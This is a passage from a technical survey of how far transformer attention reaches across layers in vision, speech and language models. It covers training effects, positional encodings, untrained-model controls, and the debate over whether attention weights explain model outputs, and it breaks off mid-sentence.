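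In the DINOv3 model, attention distance was shortest around layer 11 and then increased over much of the rest of the network. In the masked autoencoder, after long training, attention was markedly local around layers 8 and 9. A comparison of only the lowest and highest layers, like the one by Raghu and colleagues, would not show this very local attention near the middle of both models.

The two models also differ in how they encode position, how they crop pictures and how long they train, so the objective may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

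In the late layers of the DINOv3 model, attention entropy rose along with attention distance, so the heads probably spread their attention more widely. Attention sinks could in principle also increase the distance in this model, which had no register tokens to absorb them, but a single strong sink would have lowered entropy.

### A gradient from cut-and-pasted pictures

In May 2026, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* showed that a change in the training procedure can be enough to produce the local heads that the large ImageNet models lack, even without a huge number of pictures. Its model has 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 2.4 million parameters, less than 1 percent as many as ViT-L. It was trained from random weights to classify small photographs, using datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 images.

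The baseline procedure randomly cropped and flipped the pictures. The newer procedure added three techniques:

- AutoAugment changes a picture's colors and geometry. For Tiny-ImageNet, one of the three collections, random color changes took its place.
- Label smoothing makes the correct label slightly less than fully certain.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels by area. If a piece of a truck covers 30 percent of a cat picture, the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck.

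The architecture, optimizer and learning rates stayed the same. The table shows the distance of the most local of the 64 heads, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. On this scale, an adjacent patch is at 0.10 and evenly spread attention scores 0.42.

| Pictures | Lowest head distance, baseline | Lowest head distance, newer procedure | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, newer procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
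| CIFAR-10 | 0.317 | 0.199 | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.316 | 0.008 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.301 | 0.244 | 34.9% | 41.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the whole first layer became local. Attention distance then rose with depth until the last layers resembled those of the baseline, so the rise came from the early layers becoming more local. The effect was much weaker on the other two datasets, where even the most local head attended about two patch widths away on average.

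The head with a mean attention distance of 0.008 is so local that it barely mixes patches. The nearest other patch is 0.10 away, so at most 8 percent of the head's patch weight can go to other patches, and the rest stays on the query patch. The paper compares the new gradient to the local-to-global structure of a convolutional network, but a convolution combines neighboring positions, which this head hardly does. The measurement also leaves out the weight on the summary token, so it doesn't show how active the head is.

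To find out which technique was responsible, the study trained the model on CIFAR-100 with all eight combinations:

| AutoAugment | Label smoothing | CutMix | Lowest head distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.316 | 48.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.315 | 49.2% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.254 | 55.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.210 | 55.6% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.021 | 55.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.024 | 55.1% |
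| Yes | No | Yes | 0.009 | 60.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.008 | 63.4% |

The lowest distance was at most 0.024 in runs with CutMix and at least 0.210 in runs without it. The paper concludes that the other two techniques have no independent effect on locality. That seems right for label smoothing but too strong for AutoAugment, which lowered the distance in all four pairs of runs that differ only in its use. AutoAugment's effect was far smaller than CutMix's, though, and could partly be chance.

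These runs also help answer an objection from the first section, that a model without a gradient may have learned less about its pictures. Training with AutoAugment alone and with CutMix alone gave almost the same accuracy, 55.2 and 55.1 percent, but only CutMix produced very local heads. Two models can therefore classify the same photographs about equally well with very different attention ranges in their early layers. This weakens the data claim, that the gradient mirrors a hierarchy in the pictures.

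The paper's explanation is that CutMix forces a model to classify from part of a picture, which rewards features from small neighborhoods. Another possibility is that local attention keeps the two pasted pictures apart, since a patch of cat gains little from attending to a patch of truck. The study didn't test either explanation. Training with a rectangle blanked out, instead of filled from another picture, would help distinguish them because it hides part of the image without adding a second one. If very local heads still appeared, the first explanation would be more likely.

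The experiment has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It used one small architecture and one random seed per condition, so it is unknown how much the distances would vary between runs. The eight-way comparison covers only CIFAR-100, where the effect was by far the largest. A single unusual head can also change the lowest of 64 values.

### Networks that grow during training

Unlike CutMix, which alters the training pictures, the experiment by Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues changed only when the network's layers were added. Their masked autoencoder started with four layers. At each of five points in training, they copied four existing layers and inserted the copies, bringing the total to 24. Each copy had its own weights and could then change independently of the original. A control model had all 24 layers from the start and trained on the same pictures for the same 50,000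 steps.

The grown model's attention followed a four-layer cycle. In the first layer of each cycle, attention was broad, and every patch attended to much the same places. Attention narrowed in the second layer, was most local in the third, and widened again in the fourth. It also depended most on the position of the query in the third layer. Mean attention distance peaked near layers 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. The control model's attention also varied from layer to layer, but without a regular cycle.

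Attention range fell and rose again in each of the six groups of four layers. A hierarchy of scales in the photographs can't easily explain this, because if the layers progressed from edges to parts to whole objects, the range should increase only once over the depth of the network. The control model was trained on the same photographs with the same objective, so the difference between the two models has to come from the way the network grew.

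Copying offers a simple mechanism. Call the first four layers A, B, C and D. A copied layer starts out with exactly the same query and key matrices as its original, so it is likely to have a similar attention pattern. Copying all four gives

A B C D A B C D

and the next round of copying repeats the pattern again. The cycle survives even if the copied layers start in the middle of a group. One of the three methods in the study, called LIDAS, next copies the third to sixth layers, C D A B, and inserts the copies directly after them:

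A B C D A B **C D A B** C D

The result is again A B C D three times. Any four consecutive layers of a four-layer cycle contain each type once, so inserting a copy of them directly after the originals keeps the order. This fits the finding that all three copying methods produced the cycle, both in the 24-layer model and in a larger 32-layer one.

The attention cycle also persisted after the copying ended. In a longer run, the model reached its full depth at step 35,710 and continued training. By step 500,000, the strong similarity between the weights of its later groups of layers had largely faded, but the cycle was still recognizable, although weaker and less regular in the later layers. A simple classifier trained on the model's output vectors reached 76.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.2 percent for the control.

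The study always grew the image encoder four layers at a time, so a stronger test would be to grow it by three or six and see whether the length of the cycle changes to match. However, when a 24-layer network with no growth phase learned from a fixed, already trained teacher, the accuracy of classifiers on its successive layers rose in steps of roughly four layers. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that copying therefore can't be the only cause of such steps. That network's attention also varied strongly between layers, but less regularly than in the grown networks.

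Growth affected DINOv3 differently. The grown models attended locally around layers 3 to 6, whereas the fixed-depth control reached its shortest attention distance around layer 11. The grown models then attended broadly through much of the middle of the network, where the control was still local. The profiles were similar again by the last layers.

| Model with 24 layers | Where attention is most local |
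|---|---|
| MAE, fixed depth, 500,000 steps | A marked local stretch around layers 8–9 |
| MAE, grown | The third layer of each group of four |
| DINOv3, fixed depth | Around layer 11 |
| DINOv3, grown | Around layers 3–6 |

The attention pattern also depended on when the model grew and what it learned to match. When the DINOv3 models spent more of their training at shallow depths, the local phase moved into the first few layers. When a grown DINOv3 model learned from a fixed teacher instead of a running average of itself, a cycle appeared there too, with attention most local near layers 6, 10, 14 and 18.

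These shifts had little effect on performance. The DINOv3 model with a fixed depth scored 83.4 percent on the classifier test, and both main grown versions scored 83.7 percent. A label such as "layer 5 handles local detail" may therefore be true of one model and false of another that has the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, and was trained on the same images with the same objective.

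### Speech encoders that narrow with depth

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) found the opposite order in an early study of speech recognition, *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*. They examined the encoder, the part of the model that processes the recording before another part writes out the text. It had 12 layers with four heads each, and every position could attend to the whole recording. They trained one version on 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and another on 260 hours of telephone conversations.

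They measured how close each head's attention stayed to the diagonal of its map, where a token attends to itself. For the query at position i, the score is

Cᵢ = 1 − (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · |i − j|) / (largest possible distance from i)

and the average over all queries is the head's diagonality. A head that attends only to its own position scores 1. Evenly spread attention scores about 0.56 in a long recording. The table gives the results for the first version.

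| Layers | Average diagonality per layer | Range across heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.61 |
| 2–5 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.61–0.84 |
| 6–8 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.63–0.99 |
| 9–10 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.66–0.94 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.95 |

The first layer's score is close to the score for evenly spread attention, so its heads may average over the whole recording without selecting particular distant sounds. An entropy measurement would show whether they do. Diagonality increased unevenly in later layers, with the largest jump at layer 6. In layers 6 to 8, two heads attended almost only to their own position and the other two attended much more widely, so the layer averages don't describe either pair well. The last layer was still not completely local, as its score corresponds to a mean distance of roughly half a second in a ten-second recording.

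The attention maps in this paper come from a single recording, while the diagonality scores cover a whole test set. An earlier paper by the same team, *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?* (2020), averaged the maps over another set of recordings and also found broad attention in the lowest layer and nearly diagonal attention in the highest.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the upper layers need attention at all. They trained new models, still with 12 layers, in which the top layers had a feed-forward network but no attention.

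| Top layers without attention | Character errors, read speech | Word errors, telephone speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 4.2% | not tested |

The models did about as well without attention in the top two layers, but worse without it in a third layer as well. Removing the top two layers entirely raised character errors on read speech to 4.0 percent, so those layers did useful work without moving information between positions. Differences of 0.1 points are too small to mean much. The experiment shows that a good speech encoder can do without long-range attention in its top layers, which contradicts the function claim for this task. It doesn't show what the top layers of the original model were doing, because each model trained from the start without the missing attention and its lower layers could have learned to compensate.

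Zhang and colleagues describe the context available to each position as growing from layer to layer, even as attention narrows. On their account, the lower layers collect enough context for the upper ones to work on each moment separately. Vectors in the upper layers can therefore contain information from a wider range of positions than those in the lower layers, even though attention there covers a shorter range.

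Speech may differ from images because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, sounds are short and arrive in order, and each written character usually depends on a brief stretch of audio. An image's label can depend on the whole image.

The training objective probably strengthens this difference. A method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) contributed 30 percent of the encoder's training loss for read speech and 20 percent for telephone speech. It requires the encoder's final vectors to produce the text in the order of the recording. Each final vector therefore has to represent what the speaker is saying around that moment, and mixing in distant sounds could blur it. An image classifier that predicts from a single summary token has no such requirement for its patches.

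The lower layers weren't local, possibly because two convolutional layers had already combined neighboring slices of sound before the first attention layer, so each token covered seven of the original audio frames. The hybrid image models also did some local processing before attention, and they too had fewer very local heads. Broad attention in the first layer might also help the encoder pick up things that stay constant through a recording, such as the speaker's voice or background noise, but the study didn't test this.

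The contrastively trained music model mentioned in the first section went from local to global attention, so audio input alone doesn't determine the direction. Training the same speech encoder with and without the convolutional layers, and with and without CTC, would show how much each contributes to the reversal.

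## What architecture and initialization produce without learned structure

Training can greatly change attention range, as the image experiments showed, but part of any range profile comes from the model's architecture and random initial weights. Before attributing a local-to-global pattern to the data, a researcher needs to know what pattern the same model would have without training.

### Attention before training

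In most transformers, an untrained head attends almost evenly to every token it can access. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that small random starting weights keep the dot products of queries and keys close to zero, and the softmax turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal weights. The mean attention distance is therefore about the same in every layer, at around 256 tokens for a causal model on a 1,024-token text.

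Before training, these models therefore already have long-range attention, but their attention distance does not rise with depth. Suppose after training the mean distance is 20 tokens in the first layer and 250 in the last. By this measure, training changed the first layer far more. The last layer may have learned to select distant tokens, or it may still be averaging over the text much as it did before training.

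### Distance penalties

Some positional encodings favor nearby tokens from the start. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced attention with linear biases (ALiBi), which subtracts m·x from the score of a token x positions back. The slope m is fixed before training. A layer with eight heads uses the slopes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

If token content has no effect, a head that subtracts mx from the attention score of a token x positions back gives that token a weight proportional to e⁻ᵐˣ. With a long enough history, the head's mean attention distance is then 1/(eᵐ − 1) positions.

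| Slope | Mean distance without content | Extra score a token 100 back needs to match the query's own token |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 tokens | 50 |
| 1/8 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 1/32 | 31.5 | 3.1 |
| 1/256 | 255.5 | 0.4 |

An untrained ALiBi model already has both local and long-range heads, so this mixture doesn't come from the data. The slopes depend only on the number of heads, so every layer starts with the same mixture and the same average attention distance, about 63 tokens. ALiBi alone therefore doesn't make attention distance increase with depth.

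Training can't change the slopes, but it can change the content scores enough to outweigh the distance penalty. This is easy for the head with a slope of 1/256 and very hard for the one with a slope of 1/2. The language model T5 instead learns the bias for each distance, so training can change the distance preference directly.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Gemma models use, has a weaker connection with distance. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For arrows of length 1, a pair adds

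cos(gx − φ)

to the score of a token x positions back. Here g is the pair's rotation speed in radians per token, and φ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

The standard formula gives a head with eight-number keys the speeds 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If every query arrow starts out aligned with its key arrow, φ is 0 and the score at distance x is cos x + cos 0.1x + cos 0.01x + cos 0.001x. This is 4 at distance 0, but the fast pairs soon rotate out of alignment with the slow ones, so the score is 2.0 at 3 tokens, 3.8 at 6, 1.1 at 30 and 0.1 at 300. *CoMemo* (2025) gives a general version of this argument, which puts an upper limit on the size of the score at each distance but doesn't determine the score itself.

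The decline also depends on the arrows starting out aligned. If a head learns starting angles of φ = 30g, its score peaks 30 tokens back. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest weight at that distance. They also show that with random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance, so RoPE gives an untrained model no average preference for near tokens.

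Barbero and colleagues found that the queries and keys in a trained Gemma 7B relied mostly on the slowest rotations, which barely distinguish neighboring positions. The fast rotations mattered most in the first and last layers, where Gemma had learned some very local heads that used them to attend by position alone. One such head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and one in the last layer attended to the query's own token.

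### How the causal mask favors early tokens

Stacking causal layers shifts influence towards the start of the text, even if each layer favors nearby tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* by treating the tokens as points in a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it. Information from the first token can reach every position, and no other token's information can reach the first.

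Suppose a sequence has three tokens and attention weight halves with each step back. The first token can attend only to itself. The second gives 2/3 of its weight to itself and 1/3 to the first. The third gives 4/7 to itself, 2/7 to the second and 1/7 to the first.

After two such layers, information from the first token reaches the third in three ways:

- The third token attends to the first in the second layer, which contributes 1/7.
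- It attends to the second token, which attended to the first a layer earlier. This contributes 2/7 × 1/3.
- It attends to itself, having attended to the first token a layer earlier. This contributes 4/7 × 1/7.

The total is 0.32, more than twice the share after one layer. The table shows where the third token's information comes from as layers are added.

| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
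|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The third token's mean attention distance is 0.57 in every layer, but the information it holds comes from an average of 1.3 positions back after three layers and almost 2 after ten. Later layers of an untrained model can therefore hold information from further away even though they attend no further back than earlier layers.

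Wu and colleagues prove that with a causal mask and bounded weights, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of the text. With an ALiBi-style penalty, at any finite depth, influence peaks at a distance that grows in proportion to the number of layers. For a slope of 1/2, the peak moves back about 1.5 tokens with each added layer.

The proof leaves out the residual stream. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added it and compared the predictions with the measured influence of each input token in trained models. They defined the error as the average distance, as a fraction of text length, that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measurement. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, the average error fell from 0.62 without the residual stream to 0.09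 with it. The new predictions were usually U-shaped, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the text.

For five ALiBi models, the prediction ignored the content of the text and used only the mask, the slopes and the measured strength of attention relative to the residual stream. Its error was between 0.02 and 0.15, so much of the average influence profile of these trained models follows from their design. However, the strength of attention was measured in the trained models, and averaging over 1,000 texts hides how the heads treat particular words.

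### Normalization and nearby tokens

The drift towards early tokens seemed to conflict with observations that text-generating transformers favor recent ones. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length before attention.

Suppose four tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the first layer replaces each vector with the average of itself and all earlier ones. The fourth token's new vector then has the same dot product, 0.25, with each of the three before it. But the new vectors differ in length, because averaging more orthogonal vectors gives a shorter result. After all four are rescaled to length 1, the fourth token's dot products are 0.50 with the first token, 0.71 with the second and 0.87 with the third. The third scores highest because its vector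 averages almost the same tokens as the fourth's.

Kim and colleagues prove that this preference appears in the second layer's scores when vectors are long and the model has no learned weights. In their simulations it was often small. They counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens got the higher score, where 50 percent means no preference:

| Starting vectors | 16 numbers per vector | 64 numbers per vector |
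|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Sharing a common direction | 63.8% | 55.4% |
| Sharing a common direction, with a residual stream | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The token vectors of trained models usually do share a common direction, so the lower rows are more realistic.

This result is compatible with the one from Wu and colleagues because it concerns the scores in a single layer, while theirs concerns influence accumulated over many layers. A layer's scores can favor recent tokens even as the accumulated influence shifts towards the first token.

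However, the simulation uses the same vector as both query and key. A real untrained head computes the query and key with separate random matrices, and reversing every sign in one matrix would turn a preference for near tokens into a preference for far ones. The original and reversed matrices are equally likely, so untrained heads should show no recency bias on average. Nearby tokens do still have similar vectors, and training can turn that similarity into local attention by learning queries that match similar keys.

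Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured that similarity directly. They trained six-layer causal models on four small tasks, such as reversing a string of digits, with five random seeds each. In the untrained models, after one layer, the nearer of two positions was the more similar one in 97 to 99 percent of comparisons. By the sixth layer, the figure was 99 to 100 percent in untrained models but 76 to 85 percent in trained ones. Training weakened the pattern, though someone who examined only the trained models might have attributed it to learning.

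### A learned bias in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector instead of using ALiBi or RoPE, so it has to learn any preference for nearby positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found such a preference in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 by analyzing its weights alone.

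Each query and each key in this layer combines a token part and a position part. Their dot product expands into four terms, and a constant in the query adds two more that depend only on the attended token or its position. Two of the six terms involve position alone. One rises fairly steadily, much like an ALiBi penalty, towards later positions, which are the nearer ones in a causal model. The other oscillates but is also high for near positions. Together they concentrate attention on the closest tokens.

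The term that compares the two tokens shows which words a head links. In head 7, the best match for "iens" among the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens is "sap", which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores picked out token pairs common in a large text collection, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40.

On real text, head 7 attended to the nearest tokens, as predicted from its position terms. Head 1 attended mainly to the query's own token, because its token term strongly favors identical tokens and outweighs the position terms.

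GPT-2 learned both kinds of preference, but only the token term reflects which words belong together. The analysis covers one layer of one small model, and its separation of token from position doesn't apply directly to later layers, where the vectors already mix information from many positions.

### The controls that a claim of learned hierarchy needs

| Comparison with the trained model | What it helps to identify |
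|---|---|
| The same architecture, untrained | Range due to the mask, positional encoding and starting weights |
| The same architecture, trained on shuffled data | Range that a model learns without the structure in question |
| The same architecture and data, other random seeds | Differences between training runs |

Few attention studies report results for an untrained model, although creating one takes little more than the model's configuration and a random seed. The comparison is useful because attention is not almost even in an untrained model with ALiBi, and because almost even attention doesn't predict other measures, such as the similarity of nearby vectors. Researchers may think it unnecessary because they expect attention to be almost even before training.

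In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) compared a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights to the fully trained version, measuring how much each input token influenced the final one. With random weights, influence was already U-shaped over 2,048 tokens, and removing RoPE hardly changed it. The trained model kept the U shape, but the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence in the trained model also spiked at the boundaries between excerpts. The untrained model had no such spikes, so they are much better evidence of learning than the U shape.

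A change in attention from its starting state isn't always a sign of useful learning. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compared attention distance in models at the start of training on control tasks and four epochs later. Attention distance shifted a lot in randomly initialized models, even though they still performed badly. It hardly changed outside the first layer or two in GPT-2 models already trained on language, which performed well by then. A change can be stronger evidence of learning when it coincides with better performance. In a one-layer model from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the entropy of two heads dropped during the same training steps in which the model solved one part of its task, and those heads had learned the correct pattern for that part.

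Ordinary random weights differ in size from trained ones, which can affect a measurement. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) controlled for this by including models whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. It tested a popular method that scores how well automatically written descriptions fit a model's internal features. The random models scored much like the trained ones, so a high score wasn't evidence of learned features.

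Shuffling all the words in a document destroys its phrases, sentences and order of argument, while shuffling only the sentences keeps the phrases. If long-range attention in late layers reflects how a text develops from sentence to sentence, training on shuffled sentences should change those layers more than the early ones. Scrambling the input of a trained model is a weaker test, because the model keeps what it learned from normal text. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite research in which position biases persisted after such scrambling.

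Wu and colleagues controlled the training data, but they measured accuracy rather than attention range. Their small networks had to find the matching item among eight and report its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks without a residual stream still did better with matches near the start. With a residual stream, the effect of depth was irregular. When the match was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favor both ends, but those with only a causal mask favored just the start, so the architecture limited which pattern in the data the model could learn.

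Several seeds are necessary because starting weights can have lasting effects. Li and colleagues fed random text to untrained models that differed only in their seed, and found that each was biased toward a particular next token. Enough of this bias survived training to identify which seed a model came from. Head numbers are also arbitrary, so head 3 in one run may have the same function as head 9 in another. Comparisons between seeds should therefore use the distribution of attention ranges in each layer.

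None of the layer profiles described so far has all three controls. The GPT-2 and Mistral-7B profiles each describe a single trained model. The CutMix study varied the training procedure, as did *Teaching Matters* (2022), which found that late layers attend over longer distances after training with labels or contrastive learning than after training with reconstruction. Both studies show that the training procedure affects the profile, but they didn't test whether the structure of the images does.

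## Whether attention weights show what a head contributes

Comparisons with untrained models and shuffled data can show that a model learned its attention range, but not how much distant tokens add to a head's output. That output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as their attention weights.

### Weight times vector

For the query at position i, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

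yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is token j's vector as it enters the head, and f(xⱼ) is its value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the size of the residual stream. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each product αᵢⱼf(xⱼ) instead of the weight αᵢⱼ alone. They called this norm-based analysis.

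In this invented example, a head attends to two tokens:

| Token | Weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 back | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 back | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 67% |

The weights give a mean attention distance of about 80 tokens. The shares in the last column give 34.

Attention sinks are the most common case of a large weight on a small vector. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight a separator token received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The vector lengths in a head typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average, but in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

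Removing the special tokens should therefore correct most of the systematic error in a weight-based profile of BERT. Some error could remain if near and far tokens differ in vector length. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones (rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while the weights hardly depended on word frequency, so a head that attends to distant function words may contribute less than one that gives the same weight to distant names. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, function words and similar tokens received nearly as much far attention as content words, so differences in vector length could matter there if Mistral's vectors follow the same pattern.

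Vector length is also an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. Suppose two distant tokens each get a weight of 0.4 and have the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0), while a nearby token gets 0.2 and has the vector (0, 1). By weighted length, the distant tokens account for 92 percent of the total. But they cancel out, so the head's output is (0, 0.2), which comes entirely from the nearby token.

### What the feed-forward network changes

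The feed-forward network that follows attention can't move information between tokens, but it can change how much each token contributes to a vector that already mixes several of them. Suppose token A contributes (−4, 1) to such a vector and token B contributes (1, 3). A's contribution is larger, with a length of 4.1 against 3.2. The sum is (−3, 4), and a network that sets negative numbers to zero turns it into (0, 4). B now accounts for more of the result than A, because it supplied 3 of the remaining 4.

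In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the norm-based analysis to feed-forward blocks using integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs so that the parts add up to the whole. They compared the maps before and after each step, on a scale where 0 means the ranking of token pairs stayed the same. The feed-forward networks scored 0.21 on average in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalization changed the maps more, scoring 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2.

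In GPT-2's first layer, the token pairs that the feed-forward network amplified most included "stud" and "ies", two pieces of one word. Such pieces are usually adjacent, so attention weights may understate how local the first layer's contribution is. However, the residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward network partly cancelled its effects.

### Different weights, same output

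A second problem is that very different weights can produce exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed this with some linear algebra. Let A be a head's attention map, with one row per query, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f(xⱼ). The head's output is then AT. With n tokens and value vectors of d numbers, T has n rows, but at most d of them are linearly independent. If n is larger than d, there are rows ã, not all zeros, for which

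ãT = 0

Adding such a row ã to a query's weights leaves the output unchanged. The numbers in ã must also sum to 0 so that the new weights still sum to 1. That leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

The smallest case has three tokens and value vectors of one number, which gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction:

| Token | Value | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
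|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 back | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 back | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 back | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Output | | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean distance | | 301 | 102 |

Everything later in the model would be identical with either set, but the measured range differs by a factor of three.

For a head with value vectors of 128 numbers, the count grows quickly with the length of the text:

| Tokens the query can attend to | Directions in which the weights can vary | Directions that leave the output unchanged |
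|---|---|---|
| 128 | 127 | 0 |
| 512 | 511 | 383 |
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 3,967 |
| 128,000 | 127,999 | 127,871 |

A head's output fixes only 128 directions in its attention weights, however long the text is. At 4,096 tokens, if the weights didn't have to sum to 1, they could vary in the other 3,968 directions without changing the output. Longer inputs make the problem worse because they add more of these free directions. In a causal model, the problem affects only later queries, since a query at position 100 has only 100 weights, fewer than the 128 directions the output can fix.

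A head may have thousands of free directions and still allow only small differences between the alternatives. Weights can't be negative, so when nearly all the weight is on one token, there is hardly any room to move along those directions.

Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output and studying the rest, which they called effective attention. In BERT, its correlation with the ordinary weights fell as texts grew from 64 to 128 tokens, and it lacked the peak on separators that the ordinary weights show in the middle layers. But effective attention can be negative, so it doesn't give a mean distance in the usual sense.

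*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) changes the method so that the remaining weights always sum to 1, and offers a proof that they are never negative. The three-token example contradicts the proof, because the new method turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Another reply is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that weights are computed from queries and keys, and keys of 64 numbers can only produce score matrices of rank 64 or less. They used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative attention maps for each film review of 66 to 128 tokens, and every map required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. This doesn't rule out other alternatives,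 and Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that the weights can still be non-unique.

Even so, a trained model's queries and keys yield exactly one attention map for a given text, so a mean attention distance describes a calculation the model actually performed. Because other weights could have given the same output, the distance doesn't show that the head had to attend that far to produce it. This non-uniqueness also applies to only one text at a time. The vectors in T change with the text, so alternative weights that work for one text will generally fail on the next, while a head must use the same query and key matrices for all of them.

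### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already been arguing about the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries information from each word to the next.

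Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, average agreement was between 0.08 and 0.47. In simpler models that processed each word separately before attention, average agreement was between 0.48 and 0.84.

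Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the model gave high weight to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They found alternative weights that preserved the prediction for many texts in every collection. One exception was hospital notes that the model classified as describing diabetes. In these notes, a few words probably determine the classification, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

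Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. They set selected attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the model's decision changed. For models that attended over sentences, in about 8 to 12 percent of texts, zeroing the largest weight changed the decision but zeroing a random one did not. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither changed it.

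When Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, removing them in order of their gradients usually changed the model's decision sooner than removing them in order of their attention weights. This was true of every model that mixed information between words or sentences before attention. In models without such mixing, the two orders worked about equally well. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent networks spread the decisive information over many positions, so no single position matters much.

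Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, with no model that could produce them. They argued that a real alternative has to come from a trained model that works on all the texts. They also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On two news collections, models with equal attention weights had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for learned attention. Altering the weights can't show much about attention in a task where attention makes so little difference.

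Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained "adversary" models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded on all four remaining tasks, although the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. Next, they gave fixed weights from various sources to a simple model that processed each word on its own:

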